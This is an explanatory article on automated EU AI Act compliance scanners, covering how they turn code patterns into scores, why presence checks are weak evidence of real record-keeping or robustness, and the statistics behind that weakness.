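# Checkbox compliance and substantive safety in automated AI conformity checking

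## What AI conformity checking is and what the law asks for

AI conformity checking means finding out whether an AI system meets the legal requirements that apply to it. In the European Union, most of those requirements come from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024. The Act also sets out a formal procedure, called conformity assessment, for the company behind a system to show that the system complies before selling it or putting it into use. Lawyers, engineers and auditors can do this work by hand, but a growing number of software tools are designed to automate part of it. Some scan a system's source code for signs of compliance and turn the results into a score.

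Suppose a company builds a system that ranks job applicants and keeps the code in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. The repository contains a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and performance. The training script sets a fixed random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that a second training run can repeat the first. Another file contains the line "import logging", which gives the program access to a standard library for recording events. A scanner finds all three and marks documentation, consistency and record-keeping as satisfied.

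The scan shows only that a file with a certain name exists and that two lines of code are present. The model card could describe last year's model. The random seed governs the training run and may not affect whether two nearly identical applicants receive similar ranks. A program can import a logging library and never write a record. The company may still be careful, and firms that write model cards may well be more careful on average than firms that do not, but the scan alone cannot show whether this company is.

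An artifact is anything a scanner can read, such as a source file, a configuration file or a document in the repository. An indicator is a feature of an artifact that a tool treats as a sign of compliance, such as the import line. The property is what the rule is meant to ensure in the working system, in this case records from which someone could later reconstruct why the system rejected an applicant. A presence check passes when it finds the indicator, regardless of what the indicator contains or does. A behavioural test runs the system and measures what it does.

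### The duties on high-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) includes test scenarios that illustrate the tiers. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace. It permits software that screens CVs, but classes it as high-risk and imposes strict obligations. A shop's customer-service chatbot has mainly transparency duties, and an email spam filter counts as minimal risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

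A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under those laws. The applicant-ranking system falls under Annex III.

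Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems, and each article includes at least one phrase that requires judgement to apply.

| Article | What it requires | A phrase that calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that runs through the system's whole life | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" |
| 10 | Suitable training, validation and test data, and an examination of the data for bias | "possible biases" |
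| 11 | Technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance | "clear and comprehensive form" |
| 12 | Automatic recording of events while the system operates | "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| 13 | Instructions and enough transparency for users to interpret the output | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and intervene | "effectively overseen" |
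| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance over time | "appropriate level" |

The model card, the logging import and the seed are proxies for compliance with Articles 11, 12 and 15, respectively. Articles 9 and 14 depend heavily on what people in an organisation do, and code contains less evidence of compliance with them.

The Act splits its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. The provider is primarily responsible for meeting Articles 9 to 15, while the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider under Article 25. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and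 Nandy (2026) criticise technical work on compliance for often neglecting this division. They argue that a firm that builds a product on another company's language model relies on that company's published summary of its training data, and owes documentation only for the layers it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data and the documents its product searches. A scan of one repository therefore covers, at best, one party's share of the duties. The provider's code cannot show, for example, whether the deployer has trained the people who oversee the system.

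### Who carries out the assessment

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. Annex VI sets out this procedure, called "internal control", in three parts. The provider verifies that its quality management system (the organisation's written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and correction) complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. It then verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the AI system after release match that documentation.

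Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further evidence, and must carry out tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Within Annex III, this route applies only to biometric systems, namely those for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Their providers may choose internal control instead if they have applied the relevant technical standards in full. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out the conditions that remove this choice, such as the provider having applied only part of the standard. AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which may or may not involve a third party.

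A provider that passes must still complete several steps before the system reaches the market. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an online guide, lists a declaration of conformity that the provider must keep for ten years, the CE marking, and registration in an EU database.

So the law does not require anyone outside the company to examine a system for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions before its release. Authorities can investigate later, but until they do, the provider's own assessment is the only examination the system gets. A scanner that searches for file names instead of reading the documentation weakens that assessment.

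### Harmonised standards and the current dates

The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be or how much it should record. It leaves much of that to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard, or the relevant part of it, covers.

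The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to save time by skipping the final formal vote on a standard if the preceding consultation, the enquiry, came out in favour. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The drawback is that the bodies leave comments from such an enquiry for the standard's next version, and providers may be relying on the first one in the meantime.

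One standard has been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard, which covers quality management systems, in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation to 14 October. The standard mainly supports Article 17, so it deals with how an organisation works. A company could follow it closely and still lack any agreed technical measure of whether its applicant-ranking system performs consistently or keeps usable logs. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, went out for enquiry in May. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness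 about how the standards are developed.

If the high-risk rules applied today, a biometrics provider would have to go to a notified body because there is no complete set of standards to apply. A manufacturer whose product law lets it avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards would also be unable to use that option, because it must have applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

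The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. High-risk systems under Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those under Annex I from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many tool pages and papers, including those by Paul and Nandy and by Tao and colleagues, still give the Act's original date for high-risk duties, 2 August 2026, which remains the general date of application for other parts of the law.

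### What a scanner's pass is worth in law

A pass from a commercial or open-source scanner has no legal effect of its own. The Act gives legal effect to harmonised standards that the Commission has cited, notified bodies' certificates and the provider's signed declaration. Where the law requires third-party assessment, only a designated body may carry it out. Even if a vendor built a scanner around the text of a cited standard, the presumption of conformity would depend on whether the system actually met the standard, so a mistaken pass would not create it.

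A scan can still be useful as evidence. A provider may put the results in its technical file, and an authority that later investigates may decide how much weight to give them. The results might also affect the size of a fine, since Article 99 requires the authority to consider the measures an operator took and whether it was negligent. But the provider takes responsibility for compliance when it draws up the declaration, and it cannot pass that responsibility to a tool vendor. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and, since the Omnibus, somewhat larger ones, the limit is the lower of the two.

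### Why companies automate the check, and where the wording resists

The most obvious reason to automate is cost. Paul and Nandy built 43 automated criteria for generative AI and compared them with a manual expert audit on two company systems. The software reproduced all of the audit's findings and cut the labour by about 75 per cent. Because Paul and Nandy tested their own criteria, and on only two systems, the figure is better read as a sign of what a well-built pipeline might save than as a forecast for scanners in general.

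Small firms feel the cost most, because they often have no one who can interpret the law. The Omnibus lets them submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Free tools meet part of the remaining need. Tao and colleagues cite an estimate of 344,000 visits to a single online compliance checker in May 2026. They examined 12 such tools, found them suitable only for early orientation, and warned that relying on them may create "a false sense of compliance". Eight of the 12 are questionnaires and only two analyse technical material, so the warning applies to code scanners at most by analogy.

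Manual assessments can also go out of date quickly, because developers may change a system the day after it is assessed. Paul and Nandy illustrate this with a chatbot that gives advice bearing on creditworthiness. The team assesses the chatbot at launch, then three weeks later rebuilds the index of documents from which it draws its answers. The rate of invented answers rises from 4 to 9 per cent. The Act requires a fresh assessment only after a "substantial modification", and because the model itself has not changed, nobody orders one. Software that runs at every release could catch the increase, but only if it tests the answers. A presence check that looks for a model card would still pass after the change, even though the card still reports the old rate of 4 per cent.

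The harder problem is the wording in the right-hand column of the table. Legal theorists call such terms open-textured because how they apply depends on circumstances that the legislator could not list in advance. An error rate tolerable in a tool that sorts a company's post could be unacceptable in one that decides who gets a job interview, and the same article also has to cover medical devices. A program cannot evaluate "appropriate" until someone replaces it with a number or a yes-or-no condition, and choosing that replacement is a legal judgement even when a programmer does it.

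Paul and Nandy accept this and try to make the judgement visible. Their software sets its robustness threshold using the provider's own documented baseline and a minimum that reflects the state of the art, and it records the reasoning with the result. To check generated text for bias, it changes only the demographic details in a request and compares eight measurable features of the answers. An auditor can then see which number the provider chose and dispute it. This is better than an unexplained constant in a script, but a documented number can still be wrong, and until the missing standards are published there is little official guidance to check it against.

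Most of that difficulty disappears if the tool checks only whether something exists. Software can reliably tell whether a repository contains a file called "model card", on any system and in well under a second, and nobody has to decide what "clear and comprehensive" means. Even Paul and Nandy's framework, which runs adversarial tests for robustness, uses a presence check for the training-data summary that a firm receives from its model supplier. The criterion passes if the summary exists and is machine-readable.

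## How a scanner turns a repository into a compliance score

A code scanner goes through a repository's files, searches them for indicators, assigns each match to an article of the AI Act, weights the matches and adds them up to produce a score. The tool's developer makes a choice at every step, and a different choice can give the same repository a very different score.

Most of these scanners are small and free. Kuziva Muzondo maintains Regula alone, and the package-security site Socket counted 41 downloads in a week for version 1.9.0. Jason Shotwell, who built AIR Blackbox, reported about 1,700 installs a month in *I Scanned 5 Popular Open-Source AI Projects for EU AI Act Compliance*. The most visited online questionnaire has a far larger audience, but a code scanner can run on every change a developer submits, and a team can set it to block a release when the score is too low.

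### Searching the files

The scanner can only find what is in the files it reads. Regula skips example folders by default, so it misses its own demonstration of a high-risk CV screener unless the user asks it to scan everything. The default is sensible because example code rarely runs in the product, but two people who scan the same repository with different settings can get different results.

The simplest way to search is with regular expressions, which are text patterns that software compares with the contents of each file. Regula 1.6.2 had 403 of them, and version 1.9.0 has 419. Regular expressions are fast, but they match only the spelling of code, not its meaning. In *We Scanned 3 AI Frameworks for EU AI Act Compliance*, Shotwell describes running his scanner on three toolkits for building AI applications. A pattern meant to find defences against malicious input matched "sanitize_filename",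 a function that tidies file names. A toolkit called Quivr passed the human oversight check because the variable "user_id" appeared in two files. Shotwell rewrote five checks so that generic names now produce a warning at most, and only specific names, such as "delegation_token", produce a pass.

A more careful scanner parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammar. The scanner can then tell a real import statement from the same words in a comment, and follow a value from one line to another. Regula does this fully for Python and to a moderate depth for JavaScript and TypeScript. For Java, Go, Rust, C and C++, it only looks for AI libraries by name, so a clean result in those languages means much less.

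Parsing does not solve the problem in the following invented program, which decides whether a job applicant gets an interview:

```python
import logging
from ranking import model

logger = logging.getLogger("audit_trail")

def screen(applicant):
    score = model.predict(applicant)
    logger.info("applicant screened")
    decision = "interview" if score > 0.7 else "reject"
    return decision
```

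For record-keeping, Shotwell says his scanner looks for "import logging", use of a structured logger, and audit-trail patterns. The program's first line is the import, and its logger's name contains the words "audit trail". The program would pass a check that needs only one of these patterns.

As written, the program records nothing, because it logs its message at the level "info" and Python's logging library discards messages below "warning" by default. If a developer turned those messages on, each would show only that the program had screened an applicant, not the applicant's identity, the model's score or the program's decision. A scanner that used a syntax tree would confirm that the import is real and that the function calls the logger, which would only make the pass look better justified.

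### Linking a match to an article

After finding matches, the scanner needs a table to determine which article each one counts towards. The middle column below lists the patterns Shotwell published for his tool, and the right-hand column gives an example of what a match doesn't show about the hiring system.

| Article | What the scanner looks for | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Error handling, fallbacks, retries, risk classification | Whether anyone has assessed the risks to applicants |
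| 10, data governance | Input validation, data schemas, handling of personal data | Whether the training data are biased |
| 11, documentation | Docstrings (descriptions inside the code), type hints, a README, a model card | Whether the descriptions are true |
| 12, record-keeping | Logging, audit trails, tracing | What the records contain |
| 14, human oversight | Approval steps, rate limits, permission checks | Whether the reviewer can and does overrule the system |
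| 15, robustness and security | Defences against injected instructions, output validation, content filters | How often the ranking is wrong |

The link between check and legal requirement is weakest for Article 9. Retrying failed network requests is good engineering, but the Act requires the provider to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring system can retry every failed request and still reject qualified people because of their age. AIR Blackbox 1.10.0 also maps each check to three frameworks besides the AI Act, including a Colorado law and the international standard ISO 42001, so any poorly matched check is reused for those frameworks too.

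ArkForge's scanner assigns a risk level based on the AI library a repository imports. The sample output in ArkForge's *I Added EU AI Act Compliance to My CI/CD in 3 Lines* labels an import of OpenAI's library "high" risk, cites Articles 51 to 53 and includes instructions to register as a provider of a general-purpose model and document the training data. This is wrong for an ordinary customer, because those duties fall on the company that places the model on the market. The import also looks the same in a minimal-risk spam filter and a high-risk CV screener. On the package page for *eu-ai-act-scanner*, ArkForge does tell users that the level is a default and that the real category depends on their use case.

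Systima Comply uses more of the code's structure. It first identifies imports from more than 37 AI frameworks, then traces where the model's output goes. Suppose a program stores a model's answer in a variable called "result", copies part of it into "score", and later uses "score" to approve or refuse a loan. Comply is designed to connect these three lines, which a text search would treat as unrelated. Systima's *Open-Source EU AI Act Compliance Scanning for CI/CD* lists four destinations that the tool looks for: a branch that depends on the model's output, a database that stores it, a screen that shows it to users without disclosing that it comes from AI, and another program that receives it.

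The finding shows a reviewer where in the code an automated decision happens, which helps locate places that need human oversight or a log entry, but it doesn't show whether the decision is any good. The finding's severity depends on what the user declares the system is for, so the same branch produces an informational note in a customer-support tool and a critical finding in a credit-scoring system. Similarly, Regula assigns a finding higher confidence when the declared field is a sensitive one, such as employment.

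Asking the user what a system is for is reasonable, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose and code often does not reveal it. But a developer who describes a credit-scoring system as "internal tooling" will get milder results.

### Adding up the matches

Shotwell published scores for his own project and four others. LiteLLM, which had recently been attacked through its published package, connects programs to many language models. Browser Use lets AI agents operate a web browser, RAGFlow answers questions from a company's documents, and Superlinked is a toolkit for search and recommendation.

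| Project | Overall score | Article 11, documentation | Article 12, record-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR Blackbox | 91% | Pass | Pass |
| LiteLLM | 48% | Medium | Medium |
| Browser Use | 9.4% | 26.0% | 0.3% |
| RAGFlow | 7.9% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| Superlinked | 2.5% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

For the bottom three projects, each article figure is the share of files that pass. Browser Use has 0.3 per cent for record-keeping because one of its 362 files contains structured audit logging. The overall score matches a plain average of the six article figures, which for Browser Use are 1.1, 5.0, 26.0, 0.3, 12.2 and 12.2, so every article counts equally. If Browser Use's developers added docstrings and type hints until every file passed on documentation, the overall score would rise from 9.4 to almost 22 per cent without the software recording any more events.

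Counting files is especially misleading for logging. Programmers often put logging in one central module that the rest of the program calls, so that they can change the format or storage in one place. If the single file counted in Browser Use were such a module, and every action of the agent passed through it, the project could have complete records and still score 0.3 per cent. A project could also score 100 by including "import logging" in all 362 files without ever writing a log message. Since a low score could reflect either a well-designed central logger or almost no logging, the low scores in the table are weak evidence that these projects keep poor records.

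The 91 per cent at the top of the table seems to be a share of checks passed, which is not comparable with a share of files. Shotwell explains that the missing 9 per cent consists of checks that need a live deployment, such as error rates in real traffic. He wrote both the scanner and the project that came first. An early companion tool, AIR Blackbox's *air-compliance*, searched for the vendor's own components and printed "Coverage: 100%" in its sample report. The rewritten version 1.0.0, *EU AI Act Compliance Scanner*, no longer requires those components and accepts any common logging or validation library.

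The counting rule also varies between releases and related tools. *Open-source scanner finds 97% of AI agent code non-compliant EU AI Act*, a post from the project's account (airblackbox, 2026), gives results for 5,754 files from 11 projects, where a file passed an article if it met at least one of several sub-checks. Even under that lenient rule, 89 per cent of files failed on record-keeping and only 23 files passed all six articles. This is less alarming than it sounds, since a file that defines a date format has no reason to contain human oversight. airblackbox itself warns that scanning file by file misses compliance patterns that extend across files.

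For the scan that included Quivr, Shotwell judged whole projects. At first, an article passed if two of its checks passed, wherever in the project the matches were. He then required at least 40 per cent of the checks to pass, with at least as many passes as failures. This method can overstate compliance, the opposite error from counting files, because a stray match anywhere in a large project can count for the whole project.

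AIR Blackbox 1.10.0 counts individual checks, and its sample report shows 34 of 48 passed, or 71 per cent. Eight of the 48 concern the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the sample project passes all eight. Without them, the AI Act figure is 26 of 40, or 65 per cent. Human oversight has nine checks and risk management has five, so oversight has nearly twice the influence on the total, though nothing in the Act supports that ratio.

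The tool can also use a small language model that reads some of the code and might detect that the hiring program's log is empty. But if the model finds that the code fails an article and the text patterns have found at least two passing checks, the tool reports a pass. Shotwell gives the fair reason that the model reads only about five files and would miss much of a project with 1,900. However, the same rule applies when the model has read the right file and found the logging inadequate.

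Regula's score has a different meaning. In its sample output for version 1.6.2, a scan of 42 files yields one warning, eight informational notes and "Compliance score: 97/100". The next line lists the highest risk tier as high-risk. The score appears to start at 100 and fall as the scanner finds signs of risk, so a high score largely reflects how few signs it found. A hiring system with uninformative function names, such as "process_batch", would probably match fewer patterns and could score higher.

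Regula separately assesses projects against Articles 9 to 15 by looking for signs of compliance. Its sample output rates record-keeping "100% STRONG" based on an audit trail and structured logging in five of seven AI files. The two files without structured logging don't lower the score, though one of them could be the file that makes the decisions.

### How often the findings are right

Few makers of these scanners publish error rates, and Muzondo deserves credit for publishing his even though they were poor. For an early test, he hand-labelled a sample of 257 findings from five well-known open-source projects, including LangChain and scikit-learn. He found that 39 were right and 218 wrong, a precision (the share of findings that are right) of 15.2 per cent. According to Regula, all six security findings were false. The minimal-risk category, which has few legal consequences, accounted for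 94 per cent of the sample, and none of the five projects triggered a high-risk or prohibited finding.

To test those more serious categories, Muzondo wrote 13 short files: five showing prohibited uses, five showing high-risk uses and three harmless ones. Regula classified them all correctly. The result shows that the patterns work on code written to test them, which is much how Muzondo describes it. It is weak evidence of how many high-risk systems the scanner would miss in real repositories, where developers choose names without a scanner in mind.

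In a newer test on 50 randomly chosen Python AI repositories, with findings labelled blind, Regula reports a much higher precision of 83.5 per cent (96 of 115 findings correct). Some of the improvement probably comes from better patterns, since the share of security findings that were correct rose from zero to 85 per cent. But the newer test used different repositories and left out test files, so comparing the two precision figures doesn't show exactly how much the scanner improved.

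Only six of the 115 findings were in the high-risk category, and two of those were correct. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent (a 95 per cent Wilson interval), and Muzondo calls the category unmeasurable at this sample size. The tool is therefore least proven on the question that matters most to a provider, which is whether Articles 9 to 15 apply. The findings in TypeScript code, also six in number, were all wrong.

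These tests also cover only Regula's risk warnings, so they do not show how often a project rated "100% STRONG" for record-keeping keeps usable records. To find that out, someone would have to run the systems and read their logs.

Shotwell comes somewhat closer to testing whether a passing result is correct. After he tightened the rules, 16 of 18 article results across the three toolkits matched the expected answers. But he had corrected the rules using those same toolkits, and the expected answers describe whether a toolkit contains certain features, not whether an application built with it behaves well.

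### The checkers that most people use

The broadest independent evidence concerns a different kind of tool. Tao and colleagues searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's GPT Store and found 45 compliance checkers for the AI Act. They kept 12 that were publicly accessible, performed an actual assessment, had a noticeable following and used the final text of the law.

The 12 tools work in four ways. Eight are questionnaires, of which six base the next question on the last answer and two follow a fixed list. Two are chat assistants. The other two are COMPL-AI, which uses benchmark tests of language models, and AI Compliance Verifier, which compares a model's documentation with a checklist derived from the Act. None of them searches source code for imports the way the scanners above do.

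The study still shows which parts of the law are easy to automate. Ten of the 12 tools cover Article 5 on prohibited practices, and ten cover Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Only four cover Article 12 on record-keeping, and only four cover Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A few questions are often enough to establish that a system screens CVs, but not to establish whether its logs are usable.

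Even those counts of four overstate the coverage. The tools that cover Article 12 are one fixed questionnaire, the two chat assistants and AI Compliance Verifier. Tao and colleagues note that a chat assistant's coverage may depend on how the user words the question. Only the Verifier examines any material from the system's developers, and that material is documentation, so no tool in the sample looks at a log. The study also measures only whether a tool addresses an article, not whether the tool's output is legally correct.

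Tao and colleagues ran six scenarios through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The scenarios were emotion recognition, hiring, a chatbot, a spam filter, a company that offers a general-purpose model, and a model built only for research. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to 1,023 for another. Only four tools' reports established whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else, although the user's duties depend on that role.

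The reports were also vague. On average, 65 per cent of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with roughly 13 to 23 per cent in collections of mostly scientific text, though this comparison gives only a sense of scale. Some hedging is right when a tool lacks a fact, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact caused the doubt. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 did not specify what the reader should do next.

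Errors can start with the user's answers. Tao and colleagues saw none of the 12 tools check whether the user's information was complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from it. One questionnaire classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user ticked "real-time biometric identification". The Act's ban covers remote identification in public places for law enforcement, so a private company with a lawful biometric system had to give a false answer to continue. The chat assistants were also unstable, with one giving the wrong classification on GPT-4o and the right one on GPT-5 in response to the same prompt.

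Two tools in the study turn such material into a compliance score. ARQNXS, a fixed questionnaire, calculates its score from what users say about themselves. AI Compliance Verifier bases its score on how well documents match its checklist. A company could raise either score by changing its answers or documents without changing the AI system. COMPL-AI produces a different kind of score, based on tests of a model's output.

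### What the makers claim

The makers of the code scanners acknowledge much of this. Regula's documentation calls its findings "indicators, not legal determinations", states that the tool does not analyse running systems, and offers questionnaires for duties that cannot be checked from code. An earlier version listed problems that no code scanner can fix, such as missing staff training and complaints procedures. Shotwell calls his scanner a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code, and leaves legal compliance to lawyers. In *Scanning Your AI Agents for EU AI Act + GDPR Compliance*, he adds that matching text patterns does not detect whether someone could alter logs unnoticed or whether a program can bypass human oversight. *I compared every open source EU AI Act scanner*, also by the maker of AIR Blackbox, says that pattern matching cannot determine whether a system's logging satisfies Article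 12.

The tools are useful if developers keep those limits in mind. A scan can reveal problems worth acting on, such as a forgotten component that ranks job applicants or a project with no logging. But their makers also print the word "compliance" next to a percentage and encourage teams to act on the number. ArkForge recommends creating a file called RISK_MANAGEMENT.md when one is missing, and its sample script blocks a release until the score reaches 100 per cent, then prints "EU AI Act compliance: PASS". Several of the tools will also generate missing documents or code.

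Posts about scan results also sometimes omit the disclaimers. In the scan of 5,754 files, 97 per cent of files failed the check for Article 9, but the headline of airblackbox's post described 97 per cent of AI agent code as "non-compliant". Then t49qnsx7qt-kpanks wrote in *An open-source scanner just tested AI agent code* that 97 per cent of projects had failed. The scan covered only 11 projects, so the share that failed could not have been 97 per cent.

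## When the presence of an artifact is evidence of the property

A pass on a logging check is evidence of usable records only if systems with usable records pass more often than systems without them. The standard measure of this in medical statistics, where the same problem arises with blood tests, is the likelihood ratio. Here, it is the share of systems with the property that get a given result, divided by the share of systems without the property that get the same result. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence either way about the property.

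### How much a pass is worth

In an invented example, 20 of 100 AI systems keep adequate records, meaning that someone could later reconstruct a decision from them. A scanner that looks for a logging library passes 95 per cent of these systems and 60 per cent of the rest, since many programs import the library only for debugging.

| Result | Adequate records | Inadequate records | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
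| Pass | 19 | 48 | 67 |
| Fail | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 67 systems that pass, 19 (28 per cent) keep adequate records, compared with one of the 33 that fail (3 per cent). The rate across all 100 systems is 20 per cent. For someone who knows nothing else about a system, a pass should therefore raise the estimated chance that it keeps adequate records by 8 percentage points, and a fail should lower it by 17.

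Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any set of numbers:

P(property | pass) = P(pass | property) × P(property) ÷ P(pass)

The left side is the chance that a system has the property, given that it passed. A matching equation gives the chance that it lacks the property. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(pass) and leaves a simple rule:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

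Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58, which raises the odds to 0.40 and the chance to 28 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a fail is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, which divides the odds by eight.

A positive result from a good medical test can be much stronger evidence than a pass on the logging check. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) uses the example of a blood sugar test that detects 60 per cent of people with diabetes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without it. Its likelihood ratio is 12, so in a group where 10 per cent have diabetes, a positive result raises the chance to 57 per cent. The test misses far more true cases than the logging check does, but it rarely flags people without diabetes.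 For a pass on the logging check to raise the chance from 20 to 80 per cent, the ratio would have to be 16, and the check could pass only about 6 per cent of inadequate systems. A search for an import line is unlikely to be that selective.

The example also shows why a tool's precision can mislead. Of the scanner's 33 warnings, 32 are correct, so its maker could truthfully advertise 97 per cent precision. But the scanner finds only 32 of the 80 inadequate systems, a recall of 40 per cent, and passes the other 48. Regula's published precision likewise does not measure how many inadequate systems it misses.

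How confident a pass should make us also depends on how likely the system was to have the property before the scan. With the same scanner, a pass raises that probability from 5 to 8 per cent in a careless industry and from 60 to 70 per cent in a careful one. The scan cannot provide the initial probability, which is a guess for most kinds of AI system.

Passing several of the checks in a compliance score is stronger evidence than passing one if the checks are independent, meaning that among systems with equally good records, passing one check does not make passing another more likely. Five independent passes with a ratio of 1.58 each would multiply the odds by about ten and raise the chance from 20 to 71 per cent. But a developer who starts from a project template may get the logging import, the model card and the risk file all at once. If the indicators always appear together, five passes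 provide no more evidence than one.

### Three sources of error

A written standard can leave out part of the harm it is meant to prevent, and improving the scanner would not close this gap between harm and standard. Suppose a logging standard requires the time, input and output of every decision, but not the score threshold in force that day. A company could follow it fully and still be unable to explain why an applicant with a score of 0.68 was rejected in March while another with the same score got an interview in May.

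The gap between the standard and the check is whatever the written standard requires that the scanner doesn't test. If the standard requires a record of every decision and the scanner looks for an import line, a better scanner could close some of the gap.

The two gaps compound. Suppose the 28 per cent in the example is the chance that a system meets the standard, and that 80 per cent of systems that meet it can explain a contested decision, compared with 10 per cent of those that don't. Before the scan, the chance that a system can explain such a decision is 24 per cent. After a pass it is 30 per cent, so the 8-point gain has shrunk to 6. (This assumes that the scan provides no information about explanations except through the standard.)

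The third source of error, the target effect, appears when people produce an indicator in order to pass. Suppose every developer in the example adds the logging import because a scanner checks for it, and 95 per cent of inadequate systems now pass, the same rate as adequate ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for both results, so the chance of adequate records is 20 per cent whether a system passes or fails. The scanner's code and the standard haven't changed, but neither result is now evidence about the records. The check has lost its main strength, which was that a fail was informative.

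Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises this as G = M + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the proxy that people optimise in its place, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the effect on G of pushing M towards its highest values depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If extreme discrepancies are rare enough, the proxy remains informative. As they become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal first fades to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and can then turn negative, which makes it harmful.

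The mathematics concerns proxies that people can keep increasing, so it applies only loosely to a yes-or-no check. But a check can still have a likelihood ratio below 1, which makes a pass evidence against adequate records. Suppose careless firms use a generator that adds every expected file, while some careful firms write their own logging tools, which the scanner doesn't recognise. If 20 per cent of systems have adequate records, and 80 per cent of those pass compared with 98 per cent of the rest, then only 17 per cent of the systems that pass have adequate records. A developer who adds a logger just to pass may start using it properly, though, which would raise the share of adequate systems.

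### What reading code can settle

Some of the gap between a standard and its check comes from a limit on what programs can determine about other programs. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

A sketch of the proof starts by assuming that a tool can read any program and determine whether it will ever write a log record. For any program A, we can build a new program that runs A with its output suppressed and then writes one record. The new program writes a record if and only if A finishes, so the tool could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do that.

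*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students use the theorem to spot marketing claims that could be true only if the product solved an unsolvable problem. An example would be a scanner advertised as able to determine from code alone, for any AI system, whether it keeps adequate logs. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to rules for AI systems and concludes that no tool that only reads code can determine, for every program, whether that program will break a given rule.

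That conclusion is correct, but it explains little about why today's scanners fail. The theorem rules out a tool that is right about every possible program, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) points out that program analysis is usually done in specific contexts where the general limit may not matter. An experienced programmer could see within a minute that the short hiring program in the previous section records nothing useful. The theorem also doesn't apply to presence checks, which concern a program's text and not its behaviour. The scanners fail because they check the text, which is easier, when they should be checking the behaviour.

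Tools that try to work out a program's behaviour have to approximate. According to *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the theory behind many of them, such a tool may never finish on some programs, overlook some possible runs, or raise false alarms. A cautious tool for checking logging would flag every route through the code that might reach a decision without writing a record. The lecture slides *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* explain that this kind of analysis, known as sound, finds every violation but may also report some that could never happen. The opposite kind reports only real violations but may miss some. A presence check offers neither guarantee, since it can pass a program that records nothing and fail one that uses an unfamiliar but excellent logger.

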